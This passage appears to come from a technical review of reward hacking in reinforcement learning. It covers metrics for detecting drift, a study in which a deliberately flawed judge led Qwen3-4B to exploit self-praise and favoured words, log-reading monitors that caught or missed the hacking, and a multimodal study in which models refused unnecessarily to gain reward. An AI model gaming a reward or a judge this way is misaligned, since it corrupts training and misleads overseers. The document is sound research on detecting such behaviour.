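Flags can't reveal a mistake that the agents share with the verifier. If the Solver believes the wrong answer 129 and the verifier accepts it, no agent raises a flag. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of accepted answers. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

### Three measures of drift

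Even an accurate verifier doesn't stop agents' assessments from drifting away from correctness. Three measures can help developers notice this.

One sign of drift is a widening gap between training reward and accuracy under an independent check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines this reward-correctness gap as the average reward minus the share of answers that a stricter checker accepts. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.74 between two checkpoints, while accuracy on 500 held-out problems falls from 58% to 55%. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.19. The fall in accuracy could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but chance is a less likely explanation for the widening gap. The gap could also widen because the model has memorised training problems, so developers should run the stricter check on a sample of training answers too.

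This measure would probably have detected RLME's collapse, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. But it can't detect inflated scores in SEPO, because they leave the pair's total reward unchanged.

The second measure is the share of wrong answers that agents approve. It can show a change that overall judging accuracy does not, as in this invented example with 500 answers at each checkpoint.

| | Early | Late |
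|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all approved | 300 | 400 |
| Wrong answers approved | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 20 |
| Judging accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 40% | 80% |

The agents may have become more lenient, or they may have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only those that are harder to spot. A further proposed comparison can separate these explanations. The late agents judge the 200 early wrong answers, and a frozen copy of the early agents judges the 100 late ones. If the late agents approve many more of the early wrong answers than the early agents did, they have become more lenient. If the frozen copy approves many of the late wrong answers, the mistakes have become more convincing.

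The third measure, also a proposal, is the scores' share of the squared advantages, used earlier to compare ways of normalising rewards. To calculate it, one first subtracts from each rollout's advantage the average advantage of the rollouts in its group that had the same verified outcome. The remainder comes from the scores, provided they are the only other part of the reward. The share is the sum of the squared remainders over the batch, divided by the sum of all the squared advantages.

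Suppose a group has two successes with advantages of +1.2 and +0.8 and two failures with advantages of −1.2 and −0.8. Subtracting the mean advantage for each outcome leaves remainders of 0.2 or −0.2. The squared remainders sum to 0.16 and the squared advantages sum to 4.16, so the scores' share is 3.8%.

This share measures how much the scores influence the update, not whether agents score honestly. It can rise because the agents improve, since the scores supply the whole update when all rollouts in a group have the same outcome. With four rollouts per problem, this happens in 12.5% of groups when the success rate is 50% and in 66% when it is 90%. Under GRPO's normalisation, the scores' share could rise by almost as much without any change in how agents score. A high share combined with growing approval of wrong answers is therefore more worrying than either alone.

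### A judge that rewards self-praise

Researchers rarely know when reward hacking starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created a known starting point by adding a flaw to a judge. A language model scored each response against a list of criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a kind of friendly phrase, a rigid format and explicit self-praise.

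Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of four flaws on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit friendly phrases on the instruction dataset or the rigid format on the health dataset.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a substantial share of top-scoring responses. An increase of 0.1 means that 20% of all responses had earned the bonus. By this measure, hacking through self-praise began at step 478 with the instruction data and step 460 with the health data, much later than hacking through the favoured words, which began at steps 116 and 91. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones, so the original criteria probably delayed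 it.

Once established, self-praise did the most damage on the test for each dataset.

| Training reward | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without the added flaw | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge that favours certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge that favours self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a language-model judge, did not show one of these declines. The self-praising model trained on the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without the flaw. An independent check is therefore of little use if it has the same weakness as the training judge.

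Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and compares responses from different steps. It sees the prompts, responses, criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. With the better underlying model, it detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three hacked runs on health questions, and showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line or a sentence of self-praise can look harmless when it isn't yet in most responses.

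The test can't measure the rate of false alarms because all six runs contained hacking. It also doesn't test whether the agent can catch hacking during training, since the agent read each log after training had finished. Early detection matters because stopping a bad reward late may not undo the damage, as when the damage remained after Li, Woo and colleagues' brevity reward faded out.

### Checking whether reward gains are real

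*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training rewards with a separate judge on questions about images. The model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The baseline was the same model after it had learned from example answers but before reinforcement learning.

The simplest reward scored responses only on whether the model refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. A model unsure whether a question is risky therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one third. A second reward added credit for words that matched a reference answer, and a third also gave credit for mentioning objects in the image.

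The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, took no part in training on these questions. It labelled responses as hacking if, for example, they refused unnecessarily or ignored the question. It also scored the new and baseline responses from 0 to 10. The last two columns compare these scores for the second reward.

| Model size | Hacking, refusal only | Hacking, reference words | Hacking, words and objects | Average change in score | Responses that got worse |
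|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Many responses can fail even when the average is positive. With the second reward, the 8B model's average score barely changed, but 41.7% of its responses got worse. Rewarding mentions of objects increased reward hacking at every model size, presumably because a model can name an object without using it to answer the question.

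Yao and colleagues also check whether reward gains come from failures. Suppose a trained model answers 100 questions and the judge labels 40 responses as hacking. The new response gets a higher training reward than the baseline's on 60 questions, and 30 of those 60 new responses were labeled as hacking. The overall hacking rate is 40%, but the rate among the apparent improvements is 50%. Yao and colleagues call this second rate the newly rewarded failure rate, and it exceeded the overall rate in several of their settings.

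The comparison doesn't quite prove that reinforcement learning created new failures, as they conclude, because the baseline response to the same question may also have been a failure that earned less reward. A stricter comparison would count only questions where the judge had accepted the baseline response. The judge is also a larger model from the same family as the models in training, and the study did not validate its labels with large-scale human checks.
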